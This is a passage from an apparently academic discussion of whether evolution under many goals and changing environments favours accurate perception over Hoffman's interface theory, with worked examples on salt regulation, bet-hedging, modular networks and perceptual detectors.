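A frog that feeds and lays eggs has two goals within one life, but an animal's circumstances can vary in other ways. An animal may want a steady level of salt in its blood every day, yet need more salt one day and less the next. Or it may live in a stable world that differs from its grandparents' world. Critics of the interface theory have used both kinds of change against it. These changes place different demands on perception, and change between generations may place none.

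### Too much or too little

Interface theorists cite homeostasis, the body's work of keeping its internal conditions steady, as the main reason payoffs peak in the middle. Barton Anderson accepts the peak but concludes, against them, that an animal's perception has to rise steadily with, for example, its salt level, and that only its preference should peak in the middle. If its percepts followed the payoff instead, far too little salt would feel the same as far too much. The animal could tell that something was wrong but not whether to eat salt or drink water.

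Anderson grants that natural selection alone would tune perception to payoffs, as it does in the games of Hoffman and colleagues. In Anderson's account, animals need ordered percepts because they adjust their behaviour within their lifetimes.

Hoffman, Singh and Prakash replied that the time scale is irrelevant. Megapodes, birds that live independently from the day they hatch, regulate their bodies from the start with the senses that selection gave them. They also argued that an animal does not have to know which side of the ideal it is on, because it can try an action, notice whether its payoff rises or falls, and then continue or reverse. They added that a food's value may depend on dozens of vitamins and minerals. No animal can track them all, but it can learn that eggs are good for it and poison ivy is harmful.

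The megapode example supports the point about time scale but does not show which percepts the birds have. A chick could hatch with separate sensations for too hot and too cold, and selection would favour those sensations in any species whose members can warm and cool themselves. It is harder to determine how much an animal loses by having to regulate itself through trial and error.

Suppose blood salt has eleven levels and level 6 is best. Eating salt raises the level by one, and drinking lowers it by one. An animal that can feel which side of the ideal it is on gets back from four levels away in four steps. An animal that feels only its distance from the ideal has to guess. Half the time it guesses wrong, moves to five levels away and turns back, which takes six steps in all, so it needs five steps on average. If the harm at each step equals the distance from the ideal, the total harm averages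 14.5 instead of 10. After a disturbance of only one level, the guesser averages two steps instead of one, and 2.5 units of harm instead of 1.

Hoffman and colleagues are therefore right that an animal can regulate itself this way, and it can tolerate wrong guesses when feedback is quick and exact. Wrong guesses waste more time when feedback is slow. If each action takes five steps to have a noticeable effect, a wrong guess wastes ten steps instead of two. An animal near the limits of survival can die from a single wrong guess.

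Coarse percepts are a bigger problem. If an animal sees levels 4 to 8 as green and the rest as red, then at level 10 a step in either direction still looks red, so the animal can't tell which step helps. An animal that sees levels 1 to 5 as red and 6 to 11 as green can eat salt when it sees red and drink when it sees green, and it soon settles into alternating between levels 5 and 6. Its colours carry 0.99 bits of information about its salt level, while an animal that feels its exact distance from the ideal has 2.55 bits but still has to guess whether to eat salt or drink.

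Trial and error also requires memory. The guesser's percept doesn't distinguish one side of the ideal from the other, so the guesser has to work out which side it is on by remembering what it did and how it felt before.

Interface theorists could have given a better answer by counting the payoffs of acts instead of states. Suppose the eleven salt levels have payoffs of 0, 9, 16, 21, 24, 25, 24, 21, 16, 9 and 0, and eating salt raises the level by one. Eating salt improves the payoff by 9 at level 1, by 7 at level 2, and by less at each level until it adds only 1 at level 5. It lowers the payoff by 1 at level 6 and by 9 at level 10. The value of the act falls steadily as the salt level rises, so percepts tuned to it would preserve the order of the levels. With a bell-shaped payoff the fall is not steady, but the act still changes from helpful to harmful only once, at the ideal level.

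With this answer, the interface theory can account for Anderson's example. But the answer also weakens the theory's best evidence that payoffs rarely follow the order of the world, because when an animal can correct an imbalance, the payoffs of its corrections often do follow that order.

Shifting needs also change the value of things outside the body. Suppose an animal with the right amount of salt does best to drink from a pool at salinity level 6, while one that is short of salt does best at level 9 and one with too much at level 3. If the colours an animal sees show only how far a pool is from level 6, it can't tell levels 3 and 9 apart. Martínez's beetle has the same problem, because one odour can mean a good tree or a bad one. Shifting needs spread the payoff peaks along the scale, and in the simulations by Berke and colleagues, a single cut did best when the peaks were spread out.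 But if the body keeps its salt so steady that the best pool is always close to level 6, the peaks cluster and separating the middle from the ends does better again. How strongly shifting needs favour ordered perception therefore depends on how much those needs vary.

### Two models of a changing environment

*Evolutionary Dynamics and Accurate Perception* (Angelucci, Fano and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct attempt to show that environmental change favours accurate perception. In its opening example, sparrows prefer to catch big worms, so a mutation that makes worms smaller spreads. A sparrow with an interface strategy still treats the old number of worms as ideal and eats too little, whereas a "critical realist" sparrow notices the change and moves somewhere with more or bigger worms. *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?* (Angelucci, Fano and colleagues, 2023) adds that an interface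 would probably take generations to retune.

Their critical realist has only partially accurate perception. To measure accuracy, they compare how often pairs of features occur together in the world with how often the corresponding percepts occur together. If green patches often lie next to red ones, for example, percepts of green should often occur next to percepts of red. The distance between the two sets of probabilities runs from 0, when they match, to 1, when they differ as much as possible. A strategy counts as critical realist if the distance is at most 0.5 and as an interface if it is greater.

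This standard is closer to full discrimination than to preserving order. A code that gave every state its own percept but scrambled their order would have a distance of 0, because each percept would occur exactly when its cause did. The standard also fits Hoffman's interface strategies poorly. Angelucci and colleagues justify the 0.5 threshold for features with two values by saying that being right half the time gives no information, but a two-colour interface can carry as much information as an ordered strategy.

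In the first model, the quantities of two resources rise and fall like waves that are slightly out of step:

*x* = *a* cos *t* and *y* = *b* cos *εt*

Here *t* is time, *a* and *b* set the heights of the waves, and *ε* sets how far their rhythms differ. The usefulness of the two resources together is

*U* = *x* + *y* − *xy*/*I*

where *I* is a constant. The last term is there because the value of two foods, such as fats and carbohydrates, is rarely a simple sum.

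Two species compete. The interface species always perceives the initial usefulness, *a* + *b* − *ab*/*I*. The critical realist species perceives the current amounts, *x* and *y*, and adds them, so its only error is leaving out the last term. The model has no births or deaths. Angelucci and colleagues treat the species with the smaller error as fitter. The interface species has no error at the start, but they state that its error is larger than the critical realist's at every later time.

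That is slightly wrong, because an estimate that is perfect at the start is still nearly perfect a moment later. With *a* and *b* at 1, *I* at 2 and *ε* at 0.9, the interface species is more accurate than the critical realist for about the first eighth of a cycle. It is more accurate again whenever both resources are near their peaks, which is about 8 percent of the time in the long run. Overall, the critical realist is still far more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.06 against the interface species' 3.31. Part of this gap arises because usefulness is greatest at the start, so the interface species keeps the highest possible estimate. Fixing its estimate at the long-run average of zero would reduce its error to 1.06.

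The more serious problem is that the model's interface species perceives nothing, whereas Hoffman's interface agents respond to the payoff of whatever is in front of them. The rule that turns *x* and *y* into usefulness never changes in this model, so an agent tuned to that rule would be right at every moment, however much the resources fluctuated. The model therefore shows that a current estimate is better than an outdated one. It does not capture the sparrow's problem, in which the value of a worm itself changes, as in Hummel's similar case of a payoff peak that moves. A stronger result is the theorem that agents that keep acting well under many such shifts must have learned a causal model of their environment.

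The second model compares populations that differ in how much they know. The environment has *N* relevant features, each of which can change in one of two ways, and a population has information about *K* of them. Every generation brings *f* harmful changes, each of which lowers fitness by *w*⁻ on average if the population lacks the information. Gathering information also lowers fitness, by an amount that climbs steeply as *K* approaches *N*. The fitness of the next generation is

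*w*ᵢ₊₁ = *w*ᵢ − *f*(1 − *K*/*N*)*w*⁻ − *Kc*/(*N* − *K*)

where *c* is the unit cost of information. Since all the changes are harmful, every population declines, and the best one is the last to die out. Its level of knowledge is

*K* = *N*(1 − √(*c*/(*fw*⁻)))

When there are 100 features and *c* and *w*⁻ both equal 1, a population facing one harmful change per generation does best if it knows none of the features. The best number to know rises to 50 with four changes per generation and to 80 with 25. With 25 changes, a population that starts with a fitness of 100 lasts about eleven generations if it knows 80 features, four if it knows none and five if it knows 95.

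Angelucci and colleagues take the distance between perception and the world to be proportional to 1 − *K*²/*N*². If the constant of proportionality is 1, a population has to know at least 71 percent of the features to count as critical realist. Knowing that much is optimal only if there are about twelve or more harmful changes per generation. So even under the model's own assumptions, selection favours partially accurate perception only when the environment changes a lot or information is easy to acquire.

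The model also compares only populations that know more or less, and includes no interface strategy with as much information as a veridical one. It assumes that knowing about a feature removes the harm, whether perception represents the feature itself or just the danger. It subtracts losses from fitness one generation at a time, although population growth is multiplicative across generations.

### Why growth across generations changes the result

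Suppose wet and dry generations alternate. A specialist leaves 10 offspring in a wet generation and 1 in a dry one, while a generalist always leaves 4. The specialist averages more offspring per generation, 5.5 against 4. But after one wet and one dry generation, the specialist has 10 × 1 = 10 descendants and the generalist has 4 × 4 = 16. After ten generations, the specialist has 100,000 and the generalist has about 1.05 million.

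The geometric mean is the steady growth rate that would give the same total growth. It is √(10 × 1), or about 3.2, for the specialist and 4 for the generalist. The specialist would win if every individual lived through both kinds of season and its number of offspring depended on the sum of its successes, or if half of each generation met wet conditions and half met dry ones. It loses here because its whole line has a bad year at the same time.

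Alternating conditions can change which perception selection favours in the frog with two colours. If laying sites limit the frogs in one generation and food limits them in the next, only one of the two payoffs counts at a time. When both tasks counted equally within a life, the compromise that grouped the two saltiest levels with the three freshest narrowly beat a single cut after the third level. When the tasks alternate between generations, the single cut has the higher geometric mean payoff, 12.02 against 11.95. If the number of offspring is proportional to payoff, its line would be nearly twice as large as the compromise's after a hundred generations.

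The single cut wins because its payoffs in the two tasks are nearly equal, not because it preserves order. The even split also preserves order, but its geometric mean of 11.63 is lower than that of the compromise. Change between generations favours strategies that avoid very bad years, which an accurate strategy may or may not do.

A line can also even out its growth across generations without any generalists. Suppose a second specialist leaves 10 offspring in dry generations and 1 in wet ones, and a mother produces equal numbers of both types. Her line then grows by a factor of 5.5 every generation and overtakes the generalist. Biologists call this bet-hedging, and *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds* explains that it generally lowers the ordinary average while raising the geometric mean. Bet-hedging could maintain two narrow perceptual interfaces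 in one species without any individual seeing the world more accurately.

Whether this works depends on how much the specialists gain. Mixing frogs tuned to egg-laying with frogs that split the scale evenly, which is better for feeding, gives a geometric mean of only about 11.7, lower than that of frogs with the single cut.

### When change favours something other than better perception

Which response evolves depends largely on how fast the environment changes and how well animals can predict it. Botero, Weissing and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change*, simulated animals whose insulation had to suit a temperature that rose and fell in cycles. A cue such as day length predicted the temperature perfectly, partly or not at all. Genes determined whether an animal used the cue, whether it kept adjusting after development, and whether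 its offspring followed one plan or two. Using the cue slightly reduced fitness, as did each later adjustment. The team ran each combination of speed and predictability 100 times, for 50,000 generations, and for most combinations the same response evolved in every run.

| Temperature cycle | Does the cue predict it? | What evolves | What the animal has to perceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, within a lifetime | Yes | Adjustment throughout life | The cue, repeatedly |
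| Slower | Yes | One adjustment during development | The cue, once |
| Fast, within a lifetime | No | A fixed compromise suited to the average temperature | Nothing |
| About three generations long | No | A random mix of heavy and light insulation | Nothing |
| Many generations long | No | Gradual genetic change that lags behind the temperature | Nothing |

The boundaries depend on the details. For example, in a later simulation from *Evolution of anticipatory effects mediated by epigenetic changes*, animals consistently evolved to use the cue when a cycle lasted fewer than 100 generations and predictability was at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They adjusted throughout life only when a cycle lasted ten generations or fewer.

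Real populations do not always follow these predictions. *Evolution of thermal tolerance and phenotypic plasticity* reports an experiment in which temperature changed slowly and predictably over periods longer than a generation. The populations should have gradually adapted genetically as the temperature changed. Instead, half of them adapted to the extreme warm conditions and half to less extreme ones, an outcome more like bet-hedging. The temperature swings may have been too large for genetic change to keep up.

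Draghi (2023) points out that responding to an informative cue can be harmful if a whole generation makes the same mistakes. Suppose an animal that follows a cue leaves 6 offspring when the cue is right, which is 80 percent of the time, and 0.1 on average when it is wrong. If mistakes strike individuals independently, its line grows by a factor of 4.82 per generation, compared with the generalist's 4. If an equally informative cue misleads everyone in the same generation, the growth factor falls to about 2.65.

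In most of the conditions in the table, selection from environmental change does not act on perception. Where it does, the animal needs a cue that predicts the coming environment, but the cue need not resemble that environment. Day length, for example, is useful because it correlates with temperature, so an animal can use it to prepare for winter without perceiving how cold anything is.

If the best salinity for feeding changes during an animal's life, the animal needs more than a single cue to learn a new preference, because its percepts must distinguish the new best level from the others. In this case the argument from changing environments is the same as the argument from changing goals, since the animal keeps its percepts and has to find a new readout. The environment must change slowly enough for the animal to use what it learns, but too quickly for selection to retune its perception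 first.

### Environmental complexity and cognition

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (1996) makes a broader claim about variable environments in *Naturalism and teleology*. His environmental complexity thesis holds that cognition exists to help an agent cope with complex surroundings. The thesis explains why animals have minds, when many organisms survive by being poisonous or growing a shell. It leaves open whether an animal deals with complexity by representing its environment accurately.

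Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, modeled part of the idea mathematically. They compare a jellyfish that senses predators through touch with one that always swims briskly. The sensing jellyfish saves energy by staying calm when no predator is near, but it sometimes misses a predator, and its sense organs use energy. They call an environment complex if missed predators and false alarms do similar amounts of harm overall, and regular if one kind of error does much more harm than the other.

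Complexity makes it easier for sensing to evolve, as the thesis predicts. But a change towards regularity can improve the senses or eliminate them. In one example, predators are present a quarter of the time, missing one lowers fitness by 35, and fleeing when none is present lowers it by 10. Suppose one jellyfish makes each kind of error 20 percent of the time and another makes each 35 percent of the time. Compared with a jellyfish that always flees, the first gains 4.25 and the second gains 1.8, before subtracting the energy their senses use.

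Suppose predators become deadlier, so that missing one lowers fitness by 70. The first jellyfish still gains 2.5, and selection favours even sharper senses because errors do more harm. The second loses 1.25, so constant swimmers will replace it unless it becomes quicker to flee.

Turner and colleagues also stress that complexity depends on how the outcomes of an animal's actions vary from one situation to another, not on the environment alone. Read this way, the thesis supports something like Dalla Riva's ecological veridicality, but it gives no reason for an animal's percepts to preserve the order of the world. The model deals mainly with a single task, and Turner and colleagues leave to future work the trade-offs between tasks that share the same senses.

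### Goals that share parts

In the simulations considered so far, a new payoff function may share nothing with the old one except the scale it applies to. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon studied goals that change over the generations but are made from the same parts. One of their problems used an artificial retina with eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects. Under one goal, a network had to detect whether both sides contained an object, and under the other, whether at least one side did.

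When the goal kept switching, the networks became modular, dividing into clusters with many connections inside each and few between them. They also adapted quickly after each switch. Networks that evolved with a constant goal were less modular and slower to adapt to new goals. Kashtan and Alon suggest that switching leads a population to a region of possible designs where good solutions to all the goals lie close together. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, later reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly.

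In Kashtan and Alon's simulations, the networks evolve after each change of goal, whereas an agent in Berke and colleagues' simulations keeps its percepts for life and changes only its readout. Selection in Kashtan and Alon's simulations therefore favours designs that a few mutations can adapt to the next goal. An interface theorist could accept such designs as interfaces that evolution can quickly retune.

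By Dalla Riva's standard, the two goals on the retina also require a network only to count the objects. There may be no object, an object on the left only, an object on the right only, or objects on both sides, and neither goal ever treats "left only" differently from "right only". A network with a separate detector for each side therefore draws a distinction that its goals do not require. It may do so because checking each side separately is an easy way to reach the answer. So the structure of a perceptual system can follow the structure of the world for reasons that do not appear in the payoffs.

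Such structure can also evolve under a constant goal if connections reduce fitness. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved networks on the same retina for 25,000 generations without changing the goal. When selection favored fewer or shorter connections as well as performance, 56 percent of the runs produced networks with separate modules for left and right, compared with none when it favored performance alone. The networks with few connections also adapted faster when the goal changed from "both sides" to "either side", taking a median of 3 generations instead of 65.

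The effect of varying goals also depends on the model. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated gene networks whose targets alternated as hosts and parasites evolved against each other. Modularity did not increase under any settings, even when only half of the network's output counted in the contest. Clune and colleagues add that it is unclear how many natural environments change by recombining the same parts, or whether they do so often enough to matter.

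## Could perception change with the goal, or divide into specialised detectors?

The argument from many goals assumes that a single perceptual strategy serves all of them, as it did for the agents in the 2022 simulations. An interface theorist can object that perception might change with the goal, or might consist of separate detectors that each serve one task, as David Marr thought it does in flies and frogs.

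### What a frog would gain by retuning

The frog with two colours would earn more if it could change how it sees the pools whenever its goal changed. It would see levels 4 to 8 as green when laying eggs, and would split the scale after level 6 when feeding. It would earn 13.55 per choice for egg-laying and 12.73 for feeding, an average of 13.14, compared with 12.04 using the best fixed colours.

Retuning takes time, though, and until it finishes the frog has the wrong colours for its task, which yield only 10.00 for feeding and 10.63 for egg-laying. If the frog makes more than about 39 percent of its choices before retuning finishes, it does better with the fixed colours. A frog that changes goals after every ten choices therefore does better by retuning if the delay lasts three choices, but not if it lasts four.

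Berke and colleagues give another reason why selection might oppose retuning. Seeing a hill as steeper when tired may help a walker save energy, but the same distortion could be disastrous in a flood, when the walker needs to know which ground is safe. They cite the psychologist Alan Gilchrist's comparison with a free press, in which a government that distorts the news for one purpose harms everyone who relies on it for others. This reasoning is strongest for an animal with several goals at once, because an animal with one goal at a time could drop the distortion when its goal changed.

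### Do goals change how things look?

If perception is cognitively impenetrable, goals and beliefs cannot retune it. Visual illusions are the most familiar evidence for impenetrability. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has just measured them.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn defended the thesis in 1999 for early vision, a limited and possibly unconscious part of visual processing. Firestone and Scholl's *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016) defended it for everything people see. They counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that reported effects of desires, emotions, language or other mental states on perception. In these papers, for example, dieters judged muffins as larger, and people made thirsty by salty pretzels judged ambiguous surfaces as more transparent,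 like water.

Firestone and Scholl argue that none of these papers provides compelling evidence, because of six recurring problems. Researchers look only for results that would confirm their theory, or mistake a change in judgement for a change in perception. Participants guess what the experimenter expects. The pictures may differ in simple features such as shading, and other effects come from attention or memory. For instance, Bruner and Goodman reported in 1947 that children saw coins as larger than cardboard discs of the same size, but later researchers could reproduce this only when people judged the sizes from memory.

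In the best-known case, Bhalla and Proffitt (1999), in *Visual–motor recalibration in geographical slant perception*, reported four experiments in which hills appeared steeper to people who were wearing a heavy backpack, tired, unfit, or elderly and in poor health. These conditions did not affect actions guided by sight. *How “Paternalistic” Is Spatial Perception?* argues against the theory behind such studies, that vision distorts the perceived layout of the world to steer people towards good choices. If the theory were right, perception would change with what a person is about to do, much as the case for retuning requires.

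But a person asked to put on a heavy backpack and then judge a slope can easily guess what the experimenter is looking for. In a related study, *Demand Characteristics, Not Effort*, the experimenters told 14 students about a planned experiment on backpacks and distance judgments. Nine correctly guessed the hypothesis, and the other five expected an effect but didn't name its direction.

Durgin, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Who Is Being Deceived?*, tested whether such guesses could explain the result for hills. They told some participants that the heavy backpack they wore held equipment for recording muscle activity. These participants' slope estimates were no different from those of people without a backpack. The highest estimates came from participants who had not been told this, guessed that the backpack was meant to affect their perception of the slope, and thought that it had. Durgin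 and colleagues concluded that the social pressures of the experiment, not the backpack's weight, had changed people's judgements.

Finding no difference between two groups does not rule out a small effect, but other evidence fits their conclusion. Firestone and Scholl cite a study in which people gave similar slopes for a staircase and an escalator, although only the staircase takes effort to climb. They also tested a report that a room looks darker to people who have just recalled doing something unethical. Participants in the original study rated the room's brightness with a number, while Firestone and Scholl's participants chose a matching grey patch. If the world looked darker to them, the patches would have looked darker too, and the effect should have disappeared. It remained, so the participants' choices could not have reflected how dark the room looked.

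The dispute continues. Witt (2016), in *Action potential influences spatial perception*, uses the same six problems as a test and presents four case studies as genuine effects of people's abilities on what they see. The measurements also need more scrutiny. *Assessing visuospatial perception in clinical and healthy populations* (2025) examined the reliability of hill-steepness tasks in virtual reality because no one knew how much a person's estimates vary from one test to the next, even though such tasks are widely used.

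Even if the critics of impenetrability are right about these effects, the effects would not help interface theorists much. If a backpack made every hill look five degrees steeper, the steeper of two hills would still look steeper. Making muffins look larger also preserves their order of size. To restore interfaces, a change of goal would have to change which things look alike. For example, the freshest and saltiest pools would have to look the same to a frog laying eggs and different to a hungry one. The studies of hills and muffins report nothing like this.

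### Attention and the state of the body

Attention is a more plausible way to retune perception. It can make things look clearer, more detailed or larger, and people can partly control it. It can also change what people see in an ambiguous picture, such as the Necker cube, a line drawing that they can see in two ways. People tend to switch from one to the other when they attend to a different corner.

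Firestone and Scholl do not count such cases against impenetrability. They compare shifting attention to moving the eyes, because both change the input to vision but not how vision processes it. This is a reasonable description of how the mind is organised, but it does not settle whether one perceptual strategy serves every goal. If a frog attended to a pool's colour when hungry and to its size when laying eggs, its readout would receive different information in each case. But this kind of attention can only draw on distinctions that the senses already make, so selection for many tasks would still act on the senses themselves.

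Animals' senses can also change with their physical condition. When a fruit fly starves, some of its smell neurons send stronger signals in response to food odours such as vinegar. In the plainfin midshipman, a fish whose males hum to attract mates, the female's ear becomes more sensitive to the higher frequencies of the hum during the breeding season. Hormone treatment can produce the same change outside the season.

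Neither change requires beliefs or deliberate goals. Perception could therefore be cognitively impenetrable even if hungry and sated animals perceive the same stimulus differently, so impenetrability does not guarantee the fixed perception that the many-goals argument needs. But these examples seem to involve changes in sensitivity, and a more sensitive nose can still rank odours from weak to strong. The changes also take hours or weeks, which is too slow for someone who stops eating an apple to throw it at a predator.

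### What partial retuning does to selection

Dalla Riva accepts that attention and similar processes may let an organism partly adjust its perception to the current task. He argues that perception then has to serve a smaller effective set of tasks, and selection preserves coarser distinctions. If this adjustment were complete and instant and required no resources, the results for single payoffs would apply to each task.

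In the four-state example, tasks A and B together require four percepts, but an organism that could switch between two perceptual settings would need only two percepts in each.

Retuning does not always have this effect. Task C reverses task A's payoffs but requires the same distinctions, so if the organism used a separate setting for C, the setting shared by A and B would still have to distinguish all four states. Dalla Riva also describes partial retuning as reducing the separation margin, the smallest task distance between any two states. In this example, the margin rises from 1/3 when A, B and C are equally weighted and share a setting to 1/2 when only A and B share one. This is because C does not separate state 1 from 4 or state 2 from 3.

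The effect of retuning therefore depends on which tasks share a setting. An animal with one setting for a hundred foraging tasks and another for fifty social tasks would still have many goals within each setting, so the argument for shared perception would apply to both.

### Detectors that serve one task

An animal with a separate detector for each task could avoid switching. Marr's main example was the house fly. Hoffman and Singh explain that he drew on work by Reichardt and Poggio, who found that a few distinct computations control the fly's flight. One measures how fast the image on the eye is expanding and triggers a landing when it expands rapidly. Others track the direction and speed of blobs of a certain apparent size, which lets the fly chase a possible mate.

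Marr thought it extremely unlikely that the fly had any conception of a surface. It had "just a few triggers" and some measurements centred on itself. His other examples included hawk detectors in rabbits and a detector in jumping spiders for the red V shape that may indicate a mate. Such detectors are quick and need little computation, but they are sometimes wrong. Marr wrote that a fly will occasionally waste energy chasing a falling leaf or a distant elephant.

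Berke and colleagues simulated perception with one dimension, the choice between red and green. An animal could have more, such as also seeing things as big or small. They concede that if its dimensions outnumber its tasks, each dimension can specialise in one task or a few, which would make its perception an interface. They expect their conclusion to hold when tasks are too many and too varied for the available dimensions, though they did not simulate this.

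The number of tasks is only a rough guide, because tasks that need the same distinctions can share a detector, as tasks A and C can. An animal could therefore have more tasks than perceptual dimensions and still rely on interfaces, if many of those tasks needed the same distinctions.

### What several interfaces can tell apart

The concession is smaller than it seems, because a set of interfaces can carry more information about the world than any single interface in it. For example, an organism might have one detector for task A and another for task B, each of which is on when its task has a payoff of 1.

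| State | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | on |
| 2 | on | on |
| 3 | on | off |
| 4 | off | off |

Each detector confuses two pairs of states, but every state produces a different combination. The two detectors together identify all four states.

If each task in a finite set has its own detector, and each detector responds differently to different payoffs, then at least one detector tells two states apart if and only if at least one task separates them. The set of detectors is therefore ecologically veridical by Dalla Riva's definition, although each detector is an interface tuned to one payoff function.

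The frog example gives a similar result with coarser detectors. The frog's egg-laying detector separates levels 4 to 8 from the rest, and its feeding detector separates levels 1 to 6 from 7 to 11. Together they divide the scale into four unbroken bands, levels 1–3, 4–6, 7–8 and 9–11, even though the egg-laying detector responds the same way to very fresh and very salty water.

### Does a set of detectors represent the world?

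Suppose the frog's egg-laying detector affects only where the frog lays its eggs, and its feeding detector affects only where it feeds. A scientist recording from both detectors could work out which salinity band a pool is in, but the frog could not act on that information. Interface theorists could reasonably say that this frog represents two payoffs and nothing more about salinity.

If one readout receives both detectors' signals, the frog can respond to each band differently. It could learn a new task in which only levels 4 to 6 are good, even though neither detector alone could pick out those levels. Two detectors with a combined readout give the frog the same information, for the same uses, as a single strategy with four percepts. An interface theorist might answer that the combined readout still serves payoffs, but so does the readout of any shared perceptual strategy.

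Recovering the true order also depends on how the readout combines the signals. In the four-state example, a readout that can only add the two signals, each with a positive or negative weight, cannot rank the states correctly. States 1 and 2 differ only in detector A, which is off in state 1 and on in state 2. States 3 and 4 also differ only in detector A, but it is on in state 3 and off in state 4. Any weight that makes the total rise from state 1 to state 2 therefore makes it fall from state 3 to state 4. A readout that learns a separate response to each combination of signals can recover the order.

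Whether the set of detectors represents the world or only several payoffs therefore depends largely on how the animal can use it. One could test this by giving the animal a new task that requires it to combine distinctions it already makes. If the animal can learn the task, its detectors are not tied to their original uses. If it can't, its nervous system may still contain the information but be unable to use it for that task.

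### Comparing the designs

The table compares four designs for the frog. The last column gives the average payoff under a new goal, where levels 4 to 6 yield 10 and all other levels yield 0. Under this goal, choosing blindly yields an average of 2.73 and choosing with perfect knowledge yields 4.71. Each frog uses the best readout its design allows, but has had no time to evolve new percepts.

| Design | Egg-laying and feeding, on average | New goal |
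|---|---|---|
| One pair of colours, fixed | 12.04 | 3.97 |
| One pair of colours, retuned instantly for each old goal | 13.14 | 4.21 |
| Two detectors, used one at a time | 13.14 | 4.21 |
| Two detectors, used together | 13.51 | 4.71 |

Retuning and separate detectors do equally well in the table because it leaves out the drawbacks of each. A frog that retunes needs only one channel but loses payoff during each switch, while a frog with separate detectors does not have to switch but must maintain both. Dalla Riva notes that distinct percepts require receptors, nerve connections and brain tissue, all of which use energy. He treats the number of percepts as fixed and does not calculate how many an organism should have.

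The number of channels matters more as the number of tasks grows. Suppose a scale has eleven levels and each task's payoff has a single peak. A two-valued detector for one task then separates an unbroken run of levels from the rest. There are 55 ways to do this, so an animal with 2,000 such tasks might need up to 55 detectors. Four shared two-valued channels could distinguish all eleven levels, because they have 16 possible combinations. But the animal would need a more complicated readout, because it would have to learn the payoff for each combination in each task.

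New goals are harder still for specialised detectors. Berke and colleagues list seventeen uses for a tree branch, from a weapon to a splint to a mast for a sail. A person is unlikely to have evolved a separate detector for each, and retuning can't help with a use that has no setting. Channels shared across many tasks can help with a new one straight away if they already make the distinctions it requires. A fly that only needs to land and chase mates has much less to gain from shared channels.

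## How much realism about perception does the argument support?

People who think many goals favour accurate perception draw conclusions of very different strength. The table ranks four of these conclusions from weakest to strongest and lists the extra premises each one needs.

| Conclusion | Further premises | What the models supply |
|---|---|---|
| Perception keeps the distinctions that matter to some task | Many tasks share the same percepts, there are enough percepts, and merging states does enough harm for selection to act on | A proof that such perception is best, but mixed results on whether it evolves |
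| Perception also keeps the order of the states | Nearby states have similar payoffs, and either percepts are few or new readouts are hard to learn | Simulations with two percepts, and small examples for the rest |
| Perception shows the world as it is | The tasks depend on most features of the world, and percepts match those features in more than order | Only a proof that the best perception separates every state if the tasks do |
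| Space, time and objects are real features of the world | The world has the structure that people perceive | Nothing, because the models start from a structured world |

The last conclusion is about the world, not perception, so someone could accept it without accepting the one before it. For example, they could think that space is real but that people badly misjudge distances.

### Humans and dung beetles

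Berke and colleagues conclude that humans probably see the world largely as it is, because humans have so many goals, from child-rearing to politics. But they suggest that a dung beetle may have only one goal for its ball of dung, and that the interface theory may be right about such animals.

Applying the simulation results to human perception requires a large inference. The argument's definition of veridical perception comes from the interface theorists, who require it to preserve *all* the structures of some part of the world. They say "some part" because nobody sees X-rays or quarks. But the simulations test only whether perception preserves order, and the winning agents see only which half of the scale a state is in. To see the world as it is, a perceiver would also have to get right how far apart things are, how different quantities are related and what causes what.

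Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Less Information Pay?* that the number of bits in a representation does not determine which relations it preserves. Whether it preserves causal and spatial relations has to be tested separately.

Humans and beetles also differ less sharply than a count of their goals would suggest. A dung beetle may eat its ball or lay an egg in it, and it often has to roll the ball away from rivals in a fairly straight line. Steering requires a graded response, and in O'Connor's model graded responses can favour ordered percepts even when an animal has a single goal. A beetle might therefore perceive directions in their true order but perceive dung through an interface, so whether perception is veridical has to be assessed for each perceptual dimension, not just for each species.

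### Two parts of one partition

Dalla Riva thinks that Hoffman and Berke are both right. An animal's tasks partition world states into groups, and states that no task separates fall into the same group. Berke is right that selection favours different percepts for different groups, and Hoffman is right that selection gives no reason to expect perception to reveal how the members of a group differ. A bat and a primate in the same forest canopy have different tasks and so different partitions. Each can perceive every distinction that its own tasks require, but neither has privileged access to the world as a whole.

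Dalla Riva compares this with the *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular species perceives it. In von Uexküll's best-known example, a tick waits on a plant until it smells butyric acid from a mammal's skin, and almost nothing else around it affects it. In Dalla Riva's terms, the tick's tasks leave most states of the forest in one group. The tick doesn't represent the rest of the forest because none of its tasks select for doing so, which is different from misperceiving it. Dalla Riva says that the mathematics captures only some aspects of the Umwelt. Hoffman and colleagues also cite the Umwelt as related to their own theory.

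Some later work connected with the interface theory also fits this picture. Khumalo and Hendlin (2024), in *Nonveridical biosemiotics and the Interface Theory of Perception*, discuss a form of natural selection that links fitness to how strongly things stand out in perception rather than to how accurately an animal perceives them. Selection of this kind can still preserve the distinctions that matter, because a thing can stand out only if the animal distinguishes it from its surroundings.

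Dalla Riva's compromise leaves much of the dispute open. An animal with too few percepts has to merge states that its tasks separate, so it can merge states as an interface does, between groups as well as within them. The partition also does not determine how the percepts are arranged, so it does not support the claim about order. Nor does the compromise settle Hoffman's boldest claim, that space, time and objects are the wrong terms for describing the world at all, because that claim is not about differences within a group.

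The account may also seem circular, since it predicts that animals will distinguish whatever matters to them. Dalla Riva answers that biologists have to find out empirically which states a task ecology separates, just as astronomers have to find out where the masses are because Newton's mechanics doesn't tell them. This answer works only if biologists measure payoffs independently of perception. If the only evidence that a task separates two states is that the animal can tell them apart, no observation could count against the theory.

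### Agreement between measurements

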